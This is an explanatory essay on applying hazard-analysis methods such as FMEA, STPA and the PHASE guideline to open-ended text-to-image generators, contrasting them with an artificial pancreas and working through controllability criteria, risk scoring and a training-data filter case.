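# Hazard analysis and controllability for open-ended image generators

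## What is an open-ended image generator, and what does a hazard analysis look for?

A text-to-image system produces pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Its core is a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on a very large collection of captioned pictures rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The system also includes the filters that screen prompts and pictures, the interface, and the people who build, run and use it.

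Hazard analysis is a family of methods that engineers use to work out how an accident could happen before one does. Engineers have long used it for weapons, passenger aircraft and nuclear plants, but its use in image generation is recent. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied two of the methods, FMEA and STPA, to text-to-image tools for artists. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) then adapted STPA into a guideline for machine learning called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Such methods require an analyst to say what the system is for and who can act on it, and both are hard to specify for a tool that people use for almost anything.

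### One request, from prompt to publication

Suppose an illustrator needs a storyboard frame of a crowd outside a bank at night and types a description into a hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a product the company released in September 2026 handles such a request. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's usage policy and refuses it if it finds a violation. If the request passes, a separate safety model in the image system inspects all the text and any pictures the user uploaded, and can stop the process there. The generator then makes a picture, which the safety model also inspects and can withhold before the user sees it. OpenAI also attaches a record of origin to the file, in an industry format called C2PA, and embeds an invisible watermark using Google DeepMind's SynthID.

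Simpler services have the same basic structure. Rismani and colleagues concluded from developer interviews and earlier literature that public demonstrations of these models often combine at least three kinds of model: a classifier for the prompt, the generator, and one or more classifiers for the finished picture. These classifiers act as safety filters, which can err by blocking harmless material or letting harmful material through. The people who set a filter's threshold trade one error against the other.

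The last stage of the route is what the user does with the picture. Our illustrator looks at it and discards it, asks for changes, or puts it in the storyboard. She may also post it online, where a stranger can copy it, crop it and add a caption about a run on the bank.

### How the model makes a picture, and why nobody can read it

The generators behind such tools use diffusion, transformers or both. Either way, the program works only with numbers, so it first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for phrases with related meanings.

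Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and adjusting the network until it predicts the noise well. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, subtracting some of the predicted noise each time. The numbers from the prompt influence every prediction. A transformer that generates images works more like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces and produces them one at a time, each depending on the prompt and the earlier pieces. Both methods normally use random numbers, so one prompt can yield many different pictures.

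Newer products add further steps or make the generator harder to separate from the rest of the system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded in the architecture of a general model that also handles text, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. The November 2026 version lets software developers set how much the model plans a scene before generating it, as Mediasat reported in *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

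Developers can print out every number in this arithmetic, but they cannot easily tell what the numbers represent. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers only to reduce its error, and nobody assigns any of them to stand for "bank" or "crowd". A concept is usually spread across many numbers, each of which also contributes to other concepts. If the bank in the picture carries a real bank's logo that the illustrator never asked for, developers cannot look up a line of code that put it there. Specialists whom Rismani and colleagues consulted consistently described limited visibility into these learned representations and limited control over them. For generators in particular, they reported little ability to interpret or directly steer the model while it is producing an image. Opacity here means this difficulty in seeing into and controlling the model, which is a matter of degree and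 affects developers as well as users.

### The contrast with an insulin pump

Opacity would matter less if the system had one job. Another case in *From Silos to Systems* is an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes, still at the research stage. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, a learning program sets the dose and timing of the insulin, and a pump delivers it. The analysts could state the device's purpose in one sentence, as giving the right dose at the needed time, and they needed only two hazards, a dose larger than the patient needs at that moment and a dose smaller than that. Both errors show up in the patient's blood glucose, which has a known safe range and which the device already measures.

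The dosing program is learned, and its inner workings may be hard to follow too. But because its task is narrow, an engineer can cap the dose or sound an alarm at a low reading without knowing why the program chose a particular dose.

An open-ended image generator has no fixed list of intended uses from which an analyst could work. OpenAI promotes the latest version of its generator for animated mascots, memes, storyboards, posters and product shots, and reported use of 4 billion images a week in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A provider can prohibit some uses, as OpenAI does, but all others remain open. Images also have no equivalent of a glucose level that an analyst could measure to identify a hazard. The same image of a crowd outside a bank can be a harmless storyboard frame or false financial news, and no measurement of the image alone can distinguish the two.

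### Losses, hazards and the neighbour's roof

Hazard analysis uses terms from engineering, including some everyday words with narrow meanings. Rismani and colleagues introduce several of these words with the example of a construction company repairing a house's roof.

A loss occurs when a stakeholder loses something they value. For the company, it is a worker's life. Leveson and Thomas (2018) deliberately leave the category open in *STPA Handbook*, so it includes the loss of reputation or sensitive information and the failure of a mission, as well as death and damage. The method can be used for images only because the category is this broad, since an image rarely injures anyone but can violate a person's privacy or harm an artist's reputation.

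A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Workers near a steep, unguarded edge are in such a state even if nobody falls. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though it could lead to a loss, because aircraft are meant to fly. "The system produces a realistic picture of a crowd" doesn't count either, because the generator is meant to produce such pictures. An analyst has to say what else must be true before the picture becomes a hazard, and with an open-ended tool that mostly depends on what somebody does with the picture afterwards.

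The system boundary separates what an analysis treats as the system from what it treats as surroundings. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. The company repairing a roof can fence the edge of that roof but not the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the boundary, however steep it is. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control the release of radioactive material. Whether a release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the next city, which the engineers can't control. The release is therefore the hazard, the deaths are the loss, and the wind belongs to the surroundings.

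The remaining terms describe how a system is kept out of a hazardous state. A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that acts to constrain another part of the system. In the roof example, this could be a site manager. The manager's control actions include ordering the fence to be put up and calling everyone down in a high wind. Feedback is information about the results, such as an inspection of the edge or a worker's report. The process model is what a controller believes about the thing it controls. Here, the manager might believe from the feedback that the fence is complete and the edge is safe. When the controller is a program, "believes" is a figure of speech that refers to its stored values.

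Now suppose a worker removes a section of fence to hoist up tiles and doesn't tell the manager. The manager's process model is now out of date, so an ordinary instruction to carry on working has become dangerous, even though no equipment has broken.

### Broken parts and working parts

Hazard analysis has two traditions because of accidents of that sort. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) goes back to military technology in the 1940s. An analyst divides the system into parts or steps, lists the ways each can fail, traces the effect of each failure and scores it. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) describes an extended form, common in the space industry, that grades every failure by severity and probability. On a typical scale, severity runs from negligible to catastrophic loss of mission or life, and probability from one in 100,000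 or less to more than one in 100.

The method suits machines whose parts wear out at measurable rates. Like all analysis by decomposition, it assumes that parts behave the same when examined alone as they do in the whole system, that they have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and that an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas, who set out these assumptions, grant that they held well enough for older electromechanical systems. Software, however, does not wear out, and it keeps doing what its programmers wrote even when that is wrong for the situation.

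In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed another account of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a property of the whole system that arises from the interactions among people, machines and organisations. On this view, accidents result from inadequate control, meaning that nothing enforced a necessary constraint on the system's behaviour. Rising and Leveson describe the change as treating safety as a control problem instead of a reliability problem. Leveson and Thomas built a method on this model, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to find gaps in control before they lead to accidents.

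The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs detected touchdown so that the software could immediately shut down the descent engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded in mid-air. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software engineers had started the program early to even out the processor's load. The program shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, redraws the crash as one control loop. Vibration causes a false touchdown signal (the feedback), the computer's process model changes to "on the ground", and the computer sends a command to disable the thrusters, which would have been correct on the ground.

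A careful FMEA might have caught part of this, since "spurious signal" is a reasonable entry in the row for a leg sensor. But the signal did harm only because of a scheduling decision made elsewhere for an unrelated reason, and a table that covers one part at a time does little to prompt an analyst to connect the two. The people who developed the rival method chose these examples.

Another story from Leveson and Thomas is closer to the situation of an image generator. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When some customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and disabled all of the cars, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, but its designers had not anticipated that the cars would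 travel on a ferry.

### STPA in four steps

An analyst begins an STPA by defining its purpose: naming the losses, drawing the system boundary and stating the hazards within it. For the artificial pancreas, the losses include loss of the patient's life or quality of life, the boundary surrounds the device in use, and the hazards include the two dosing errors.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of the controllers, what they control, their control actions and the feedback they receive. By convention, authority runs down the page and feedback runs up. The dosing program is drawn above the pump and the pump above the patient, while glucose readings travel back up to the program. The patient has no direct way to communicate with either. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow shows only that a controller can send commands, not that anyone will obey them. Later steps examine what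 happens when someone ignores a command. This warning is important for usage policies, which are control actions aimed at users who may not comply.

The analyst then looks for the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. A control action can lead to a hazard because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. For the pancreas, Rismani and colleagues examined four control actions (setting the dose, setting the time, delivering the insulin and monitoring the glucose) and found 17 ways they could be unsafe, including too large a dose and a late delivery.

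The last part of the analysis is a set of loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur and lead to a loss. The pancreas analysis has seven. Some involve broken parts, such as a damaged tube, so the method still covers component failures. In others, nothing is broken but the design is at fault. For example, the developers could have given the learning program a badly designed reward, or the sensor could sample at a different frequency from the one expected. Engineers turn the scenarios into safety requirements and repeat the whole analysis as the system changes.

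### Naming a boundary and a controller

These steps depend on where the analyst draws the boundary in the first step and which controllers they name in the second. Both choices are close to obvious for the pancreas, but neither is for the illustrator's bank picture.

A system boundary drawn tightly around the model contains the part of the system that developers are least able to interpret or control. Widening it to cover everything people do with the images brings in people such as a stranger who writes a caption, over whom the provider has little or no control. Rismani and colleagues found that a loose boundary, "use of the demo", was too vague to show whether a given hazard was controllable within it.

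Several people and components could count as the controller, but each controls only part of the outcome. The illustrator wrote the prompt, but one sentence leaves most of a picture undetermined. The staff who set the filter thresholds did so in advance, for all requests at once, and may never see hers. The model fills in whatever the prompt left open, but it isn't clear whether to classify it as a controller. *From Silos to Systems* lists the text-to-image model among the controlled processes in its main text and as one of three automated controllers in its supplement. That need not be a mistake, since a component in the middle of a hierarchy can be both, as an aircraft's automation takes commands from the crew and passes commands to the brakes. However, a controller is supposed to have a process model that the analyst can compare with reality. The analyst can at least look up the glucose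 reading that the dosing program acted on. In the image model, whatever corresponds to a belief about banks and crowds is in learned representations that nobody can reliably read. Even a controller that the analyst can name may lack what it needs to prevent the hazard, so the analyst has to test for that separately.

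## What makes a hazard controllable?

Rismani and colleagues call some hazards controllable when they explain how they drew their boundaries, but PHASE gives no criteria for controllability. Other fields have criteria, but these differ enough that the same hazard can count as controllable in one field and not in another.

### Four meanings of the word

In STPA, "controllable" refers to what designers can influence, because STPA advises them to draw the system boundary around the parts over which they have "some control". Leveson and Thomas add in a checklist that hazards should refer to factors that designers and operators can control or manage, because safety engineers try to eliminate hazards or reduce their effects, which is impossible if nobody can influence them. PHASE also counts control by developers and automated agents.

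However, "some control" is a weak requirement. An analyst who follows the advice lists only hazards that somebody can influence, so every listed hazard meets it, whether the means of control is a locked valve or a line in the terms of use.

In car safety, controllability means people's ability to avoid harm once something has gone wrong. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, analysts imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and judge whether the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time. Class C0 covers events that are controllable in general, such as a radio that suddenly gets louder. In C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users would usually avoid harm. In C2 the share is between 90% and 99%, and in C3 it is below 90%. Analysts combine this class with ratings for the severity of the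 injury and for how often the car is in that situation to determine how strict the development process has to be. The scale is hard to transfer to image generators because it is designed for drivers who want to avoid a crash, while some people who ask for a picture of a bank run want to cause panic.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has an exact definition. For a linear system, let x be the state, a list of n numbers, and let u be the inputs. The system changes according to

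dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes how the inputs act on it. The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time. The standard check, due to Rudolf Kalman, is whether the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Roughly, this means that the inputs can push the state in n independent directions, either directly or through the system's own dynamics.

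Suppose a house has two rooms, with a heating and cooling unit in the first. If no heat passes between the rooms, the controllability matrix has rank 1 and the unit cannot affect the second room. If heat passes from the first room to the second, the rank is 2, and the unit can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures, at least for a moment.

This definition is stricter than safety requires in one respect and looser in others. An insulin pump can lower a patient's glucose but cannot raise it, so it cannot bring the patient to every level we might choose. It can still avoid an overdose by withholding insulin. A system can also satisfy the definition even if nobody knows its current state, nobody wants it in the target state, and steering it there takes longer than anyone can wait.

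The fourth meaning comes from ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a standard that treats controllability as something organisations can build into an automated AI system and improve. It covers observing the system's state and moving it to another state, handing over control and the cost of doing so, reacting to uncertainty during the handover, and checking that all of this works. Much of this concerns whether somebody can see what the system is doing and take over from it. That question suits a vehicle better than an image generator, which usually finishes its picture before anyone could step in.

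### What a controller needs

PHASE's supplement contains better material for a test. Its account of a controller's process model lists four conditions: goal, action, observability and model. Leveson's earlier textbook, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives the same four as the requirements for controlling any process, and cites still earlier work for them.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), in an article on safety management, argue for a closely parallel set of conditions: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. Their "controllability" corresponds roughly to PHASE's action condition alone. Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *Striving for safety*, extend the vocabulary to organisations, relating observability to how people communicate and controllability to how they decide. This matters for image generators because many of the controllers are teams.

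The table turns the conditions into questions about a particular hazard and adds timeliness.

| Condition | What the controller has, according to PHASE | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An objective and constraints | Does it aim to prevent this hazard? |
| Action | Actions that steer the process towards the objective within the constraints | Can it do something that would prevent the hazard? |
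| Observability | Real-time information for choosing the right action | Would it find out that the hazard was approaching? |
| Model | A broader understanding of the process and of how the control structure acts on it | Could it work out which action would help? |
| Timeliness | No separate condition | Could it do all this before the hazard occurs? |

From here on, a hazard counts as controllable if some controller inside the chosen boundary passes all five tests. This working definition goes beyond PHASE, which uses the four conditions to describe controllers but not to sort hazards.

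When different controllers each meet only some of the conditions for controlling a hazard, they can control it together only if information passes between them. In their analysis of an image tool, Rismani and colleagues identify a possible gap of this kind, in which the product team sets limits on the model but gets no feedback from the classifier that inspects the finished pictures. A hazard could then get through even though the team can adjust the model and the classifier can detect the problem.

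Timeliness has its own row because a controller can meet the other four conditions and still act too late. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of an automated car travelling fast towards stationary traffic. Accelerating doesn't cause a collision immediately, but it can bring the car to a point where braking can no longer prevent one, so the controller has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong.

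Delays also build up around the control loop. *Engineering a Safer World* separates the time a device takes to respond to a command, the time the process takes to respond to the device, and the interval between sensor readings. Faster feedback may be less accurate. In Ontario's public water supply, for example, local utilities can measure leftover chlorine for a quick sign of possible contamination, while analysing water samples gives a more accurate result later. A controller that waits for the more accurate result may be too late to act on it.

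### The insulin pump

One hazard of an artificial pancreas in use is too large a dose. Its controller is a program trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Rismani and colleagues describe the system as human-out-of-the-loop because the patient takes no active part in controlling it.

The program's aim is explicit because its developers have to write down the reward. They can write it badly, as in one PHASE loss scenario where the reward favours short-term drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health. But a physician can ask what the reward measures and object to it.

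The program can also prevent an overdose by ordering a smaller dose, unless a damaged valve or a badly tuned pump controller stops the pump from following its commands. Feedback comes from the glucose sensor, which can break or detach, but engineers know how to look for these faults.

Understanding is less secure because the program learns how patients respond to insulin from a simulation, which Rismani and colleagues warn may omit underrepresented populations or important physiological signs. The device was motivated partly by the fact that clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups, so standard doses suit them less well. The program may therefore have learned least about the patients who could benefit most from personal dosing.

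Timing is difficult too. A pump can't take insulin back, and a dose keeps working after delivery, so the program has to withhold insulin before the readings fall. For this case, Rismani and colleagues cite research by Basu and colleagues (2023) whose title mentions the delayed and prolonged effects of drugs.

By this test, the overdose is controllable if the sensor works, the reward is sound, and the program's model fits the patient well enough for the program to act early. A team can check each of these conditions. This does not show that the device is safe, because the analysts did not study real operating settings.

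### The image model while it generates

A boundary around the image model alone, from when it receives the illustrator's prompt to when it completes the picture, excludes the filters, the illustrator and her audience. The model is then the only candidate for a controller. An example of a hazard is that the model completes a realistic picture of a run on a real bank for somebody who means to pass it off as news.

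The model comes closest to meeting the condition that a means of control exists. Its arithmetic determines every part of the picture, so some change to the arithmetic would remove the bank's name or make the scene look drawn. Finding that change is harder, and experiments are needed to show how far developers can steer a model during generation.

An image generator's aim is weaker, because training rewards the model for predicting noise or the next piece of a picture, and neither objective concerns false news. Developers can give the model a substitute aim by training it further to avoid certain kinds of picture, but an honest storyboard frame can be the same kind of picture as a forged news picture.

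A diffusion model receives a kind of feedback, since the half-finished picture goes back into the network at every step. This feedback contains information about the picture, but none about who typed the prompt or where the picture will go, beyond what the prompt reveals.

Understanding is also hard to verify. To recognise this hazard, the model would need to represent whether the bank is in trouble and how readers would interpret the image. Its learned representations might include some of that, but nobody can reliably check. The pump's developers can check more easily, by comparing the glucose level a dose was supposed to produce with the reading that follows.

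The image model has a different timing problem from the pump's program, which risks acting too late. The model finishes before any harm is done, but the facts that would justify withholding the picture may not exist yet, because the user may not have written the caption or chosen where to post it.

The aim, the feedback and the understanding are all weaker for an image generator, and the model's power over the pixels doesn't make up for that. The model's opacity explains only part of the weakness. If researchers could read every representation in the model, they would improve the understanding somewhat, and probably the means as well, but they still would not learn what the user intended to do with the picture. The dosing program's hazard is controllable even though the program is opaque, because the hazard shows up in the glucose readings.

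The result also depends on the hazard. PHASE also lists pictures with adult content as a hazard for image tools. The adult content is in the picture itself, so a program could look for it without knowing the user's plans. The model on its own may still fail the test because nobody can confirm what it has learned about such content, although the missing information does exist.

Control engineers often deal with unknown human behaviour by setting limits on it. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the "operational design domain", the conditions and behaviour under which a system should operate safely. For aircraft collision avoidance, it includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Engineers then look for a strategy for one aircraft that keeps the two apart even if the other behaves as badly as those limits allow. No comparable limits exist for what people may do with a picture.

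Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should maintain safety for any conceivable human behaviour, including "appropriately pessimistic" cases. In their example, a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food might put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl, which makes the task no harder for the child. An image generator has no such easy precaution against the bank forgery, since a model that treated every user as a potential forger would have to refuse the illustrator as well. Refusing can also cause losses. PHASE lists "System cannot generate an image" as a hazard and links it to five of the six losses in the case, including creativity and accessibility. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that being pessimistic enough without being unduly conservative is an open problem.

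### Rare hazards and steerable outputs

A hazard can be improbable and still uncontrollable. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move to direct the smoke out effectively. No one could tell from the estimated venting rate whether the smoke system would work when a cell vented. ISO 26262 rates exposure and controllability separately.

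A popular image generator can also produce many hazardous images even if they are rare. If one image in a million were hazardous, the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports would include about 4,000 hazardous ones. Reducing that number by changing the training data would be worthwhile, but the provider might still be unable to recognise or stop any of the remaining hazardous images.

Steerability is a different property. An output is steerable if somebody can reliably make the model produce the picture they want, which is close to what control theory means by controllable. This helps whoever writes the instructions, whether that is the illustrator who wants a particular crowd or a forger who wants the right logo and a convincing queue at the door. Better steering can therefore make a hazard worse, unless the person steering also wants to prevent it.

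A hazard can be controllable even when the output is hard to steer. Preventing a hazard only requires keeping the system out of certain states, whereas steering requires reaching a chosen one. Bajcsy and Fisac describe control engineering programs that prevent hazards by detecting actions that could lead to a later violation and changing them beforehand. They stress that detecting an unsafe input only helps if the system can also respond to it. A provider that cannot stop its model from generating adult content can still keep the picture from the user if it recognises the content in time and withholds the file.

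## What did a hazard analysis of a text-to-image tool do and find?

In *Beyond the ML Model*, researchers at McGill University and Google Research applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image tool from the first public generation, which included DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They assumed almost nothing about the model and examined the steps and people around it. Similar work goes into a filter that withholds pictures. People have to decide what the filter should catch, build it and set its threshold, often in separate teams and under a deadline.

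The researchers analysed a plausible text-to-image tool, not any one company's product. They pieced it together from interviews, workshops and public documents, and they describe the results as a proof of concept.

### Workshops, interviews and six analyses

Companies normally leave FMEA and STPA to safety engineers and people with inside knowledge of the system. The researchers had to collect that knowledge first. They held three 90-minute workshop sessions with 15 artists from six countries who had all used image generators in their work, including filmmakers, art curators and digital artists. The artists described how they used the tools and when the tools had failed, then discussed possible harms and ways to reduce them.

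The researchers also held hour-long interviews with eight people who had spent at least a year developing or evaluating image generators. Some did research, some wrote software for the public demos, and others managed the demos' release. The researchers relied on Google's public documentation for Parti, one of its image generators, for details of how developers prepare training data.

The lead author then carried out both methods on three parts of the tool's life, which the study calls scopes. Each method took 10 to 12 hours per scope, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses. Three co-authors commented on drafts, and no author had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The researchers followed the standard procedures without adapting them, to see whether methods not designed for social and ethical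 risks would still find them.

### Six losses, three scopes

To identify losses, the researchers asked artists and developers what they valued. The artists named creativity, access to artistic tools, a diverse audience, efficient work, and their own reputation and identity. The developers wanted an efficient system that produces good, appropriate pictures for a wide range of users, and they wanted to protect their team's and company's reputation. The researchers drew up six losses from these answers: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

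All six losses come from people who make or use the tool. The list has no separate loss for someone whose face appears in a fake picture or who believes one, although the researchers name the viewing public as a stakeholder in one scope. The analysis covers harm to such people only through hazards such as an unsafe image, which the researchers link to losses such as quality and reputation.

The same six losses apply to every scope, but the hazards change because the system has a different purpose in each.

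| Scope | Purpose of the system | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Turn source datasets into a training set | The training set contains low-quality pairs of text and image; it contains harmful content; it lacks diverse representation | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | Provide a demo for public and creative use | The image does not match the prompt; the system cannot generate an image; the image is unsafe, for example because of adult content | 16 | 14 |
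| Storyboard | Help a filmmaker create a video for a client | The filmmaker cannot create a video; the video does not meet the client's requirements; the video spreads false and harmful information | 9 | 11 |

Data processing starts when developers have identified their source datasets and ends when a training set is ready, so it excludes the collection of those datasets. For product integration, the researchers assumed a simple product with a classifier that checks prompts for adult content, a model that makes 16 images per prompt, and a second classifier that checks the images for adult content.

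In the storyboard scope, a filmmaker uses the demo to show a client ideas for an advertisement. The filmmaker thinks of ideas, writes prompts, enters them, receives images, chooses some, shares the storyboard and revises it after feedback.

Most hazards could lead to several kinds of loss. For example, a training set that lacks diverse representation threatens diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation, so an analyst can't neatly separate these hazards into technical and ethical problems. When a demo fails to produce an image, that is a performance problem, and it is also discriminatory if the failures occur mainly for prompts about one ethnic group.

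### A late requirement, followed from cause to loss

The control structure for data processing has two human controllers and one automated controller. A responsible-ML team decides what a good training set should contain and identifies ethical and legal concerns. A product team develops the model behind the demo. Both teams sit above the automated controller, which is the software that filters the data.

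The researchers identified six control actions in this structure and examined four: setting requirements for filtering, setting requirements for the dataset's properties, designing new filters and selecting filter thresholds. They looked for ways each could be unsafe. For example, the responsible-ML team's instruction to the product team about filtering is unsafe if it comes too late, and the researchers link this to all three hazards in the scope.

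In one of the PHASE guideline's loss scenarios, Rismani and colleagues describe a responsible-ML team with too many reviews to handle at once. Suppose this team has decided that the next training set must exclude a kind of abusive image that existing filters miss, but it is still busy with other products when the product team has to prepare the data. The product team uses its old filters, and the abusive images end up in the training set.

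The hazard exists once the training set contains harmful content, even if nobody outside the company has seen anything yet. Losses follow if developers train a model on this data and users get similar images from it. *Beyond the ML Model* links this hazard to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation.

The hazard can occur even when every part of the chain works. The filters do what their designers intended, and the instruction that arrives late may be entirely correct. Because the hazard arises before training starts, no one needs to understand what the model learns from the images to identify it.

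The five conditions for a controllable hazard help to locate the fault. The responsible-ML team has the aim and knows which images to exclude. The product team has the means because it designs the filters, but the necessary information doesn't pass between them in time. A company can correct that by hiring more reviewers, changing the schedule or refusing to process data without current requirements, even if the model is opaque.

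In Rismani and colleagues' control structure for this scope, a responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists, but the data scientists send no feedback to the analyst. The researchers take this as a sign that nobody controls the quality of the finished dataset, and suggest the company may need a formal approval step.

Such a step would work only if the person approving the data could delay the product. Some of the PHASE loss scenarios arise because teams assume that product deadlines always take precedence. The responsible-ML team may then have little power to stop the product team, even though it appears above that team in the diagram. The approval step also depends on the filters. Birhane and colleagues, cited in the 2023 study, had already found that many filters for adult content miss some of it, so a requirement delivered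 on time makes this hazard less likely but does not rule it out.

The product team may also fail to tell the responsible-ML team in time what the product is for and who will use it. The responsible-ML team then has to guess or apply generic guidelines, and the filters may remove culturally specific material that the intended users need. Better communication alone can't easily solve this problem for an open-ended generator, because the product team may not know who the users will be either.

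The other two scopes produced similar entries. During product integration, new prompt filters can arrive too late for the launch or block most of what users want to enter. The product team can also restrict the model's shapes and colours so tightly that artists cannot make the pictures they want. In the storyboard scope, the client's instructions can be late or too restrictive, and the filmmaker can give up after a few disappointing prompts. The finished video counts as an automated controller because it sends a message to viewers, and its call to action could spread misinformation or encourage unsafe behaviour.

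### One row of the FMEA

For the FMEA of data processing, the researchers listed six steps from Parti's documentation and considered how each could go wrong. In these steps, developers filter out sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, poorly matched image-text pairs, and text that is mostly numbers.

One failure mode in the step that removes sensitive records is that no filtering happens, so sensitive data enters the training set. The effect is that the model might reproduce this data in its output, and the researchers gave this a severity of 10. They attributed the failure to the lack of a filtering requirement and scored the occurrence of this cause at 4. The existing control is a check by the model development team before training starts, which they gave a detection score of 2.

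Each score runs from 1 to 10. For severity and occurrence, a higher number means a worse effect or a more likely cause. The detection scale runs in a direction that is easy to misread, since 1 means that the control is most likely to reveal the failure and 10 means that it is least likely to. The researchers took the scales from the car industry. Multiplying the scores gives the Risk Priority Number (RPN):

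RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The score for the missing filter is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, out of a possible 1,000. Analysts are supposed to deal with the highest scores first. The researchers published scores for two other ways the same step can fail.

| Failure of the sensitive-data filter | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It removes nothing | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
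| It removes only some of the sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| It also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The partial failure has the highest priority, which is reasonable because a team can easily notice that nobody ran a filter, while a badly chosen threshold may show up only when the trained model starts to reproduce private information. More surprisingly, a filter that removes too much and leaves the developers with a small dataset has a higher priority than the complete absence of a privacy filter.

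That order depends heavily on the detection score of 2, which assumes that the development team will make its check. If nobody made the check and the score rose to 10, the RPN for the missing filter would be 400, the highest in the table. The study reports no measured failure rates to support any of these scores.

Multiplication can also hide differences between harms. Consider two failures with invented scores. In one, the system produces a sexual image of a real person without their consent, with a severity of 8, an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 5. In the other, the prompt filter rejects harmless requests from illustrators, with a severity of 4, an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 5:

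8 × 4 × 5 = 160

4 × 8 × 5 = 160

The two harms get the same RPN, although the person in the image may suffer for years and an illustrator may only have to rephrase a sentence. Doubling the severity score raises the RPN as much as doubling the occurrence score. But the scores are ranks, so a harm scored 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one scored 4. It might be a hundred times as bad. The team could sort by severity first and break ties by occurrence, but it would then be making a judgement that the RPN was supposed to replace.

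STPA avoids this problem by not estimating likelihood, but that leaves an analyst with 22 unsafe control actions for data processing and no built-in order for dealing with them.

### What the failure modes covered

In six of the 22 failure modes in data processing, a filter removes too little. In another six it removes too much, in six it does not work at all, and in four it behaves in an unintended way. The researchers judged that 12 of the 22 had clear social or ethical implications. The other ten concerned performance, such as image quality and how well the picture matches the text.

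The 14 failure modes in product integration range from a prompt filter that catches nothing to a generator that takes too long. Some depend on language, such as a prompt filter that may work for English but fail on Arabic written in Latin letters. A filter may also reject harmless combinations of words because they often occur near harmful material. The researchers also point out that a filter built around one group's social norms can work well for that group but badly for another.

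In the storyboard scope, the researchers limited the FMEA to entering prompts, generating images and selecting them, and found 11 failure modes. Most would stop the filmmaker from getting a useful picture. In one, the filmmaker selects an image that could harm a particular audience, but the researchers note that this may not be a failure, since some artists mean to provoke.

The table entry for this failure shows how easily an analyst can overlook the audience when working from a list of a worker's steps. The failure occurs in the artist's selection step, and the "effect" column lists only the artist's dissatisfaction with the generated images. It omits any harm to the people who watch the video, even though the possibility of such harm is why the entry exists.

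### A filter that may delete new English words

Developers filter out non-English text to keep only captions that the model is supposed to learn from. In the study's most original finding, the researchers suggest that this filter could also remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use.

Suppose dancers in one community invent a name for a new style and use it in photo captions. The filter does not recognise the word and discards those captions and their photos, so the model has fewer chances, or none, to learn what the word means. When an artist from that community later uses the word in a prompt, the system returns a picture of something else.

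New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the filter could remove more of their language than other people's. The researchers argue that this could alienate artists in those groups and discourage them from using the tool. Other users might not notice the problem, and people testing general image quality would miss it unless they happened to include such words.

This failure is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Google's documentation for Parti includes the filtering step, but the researchers did not run a filter or measure how many new words it removed. They say that, as far as they know, nobody had recognised this problem before. A developer with access to a filter could test the idea by giving it captions with recent slang from different communities and counting how many it rejects.

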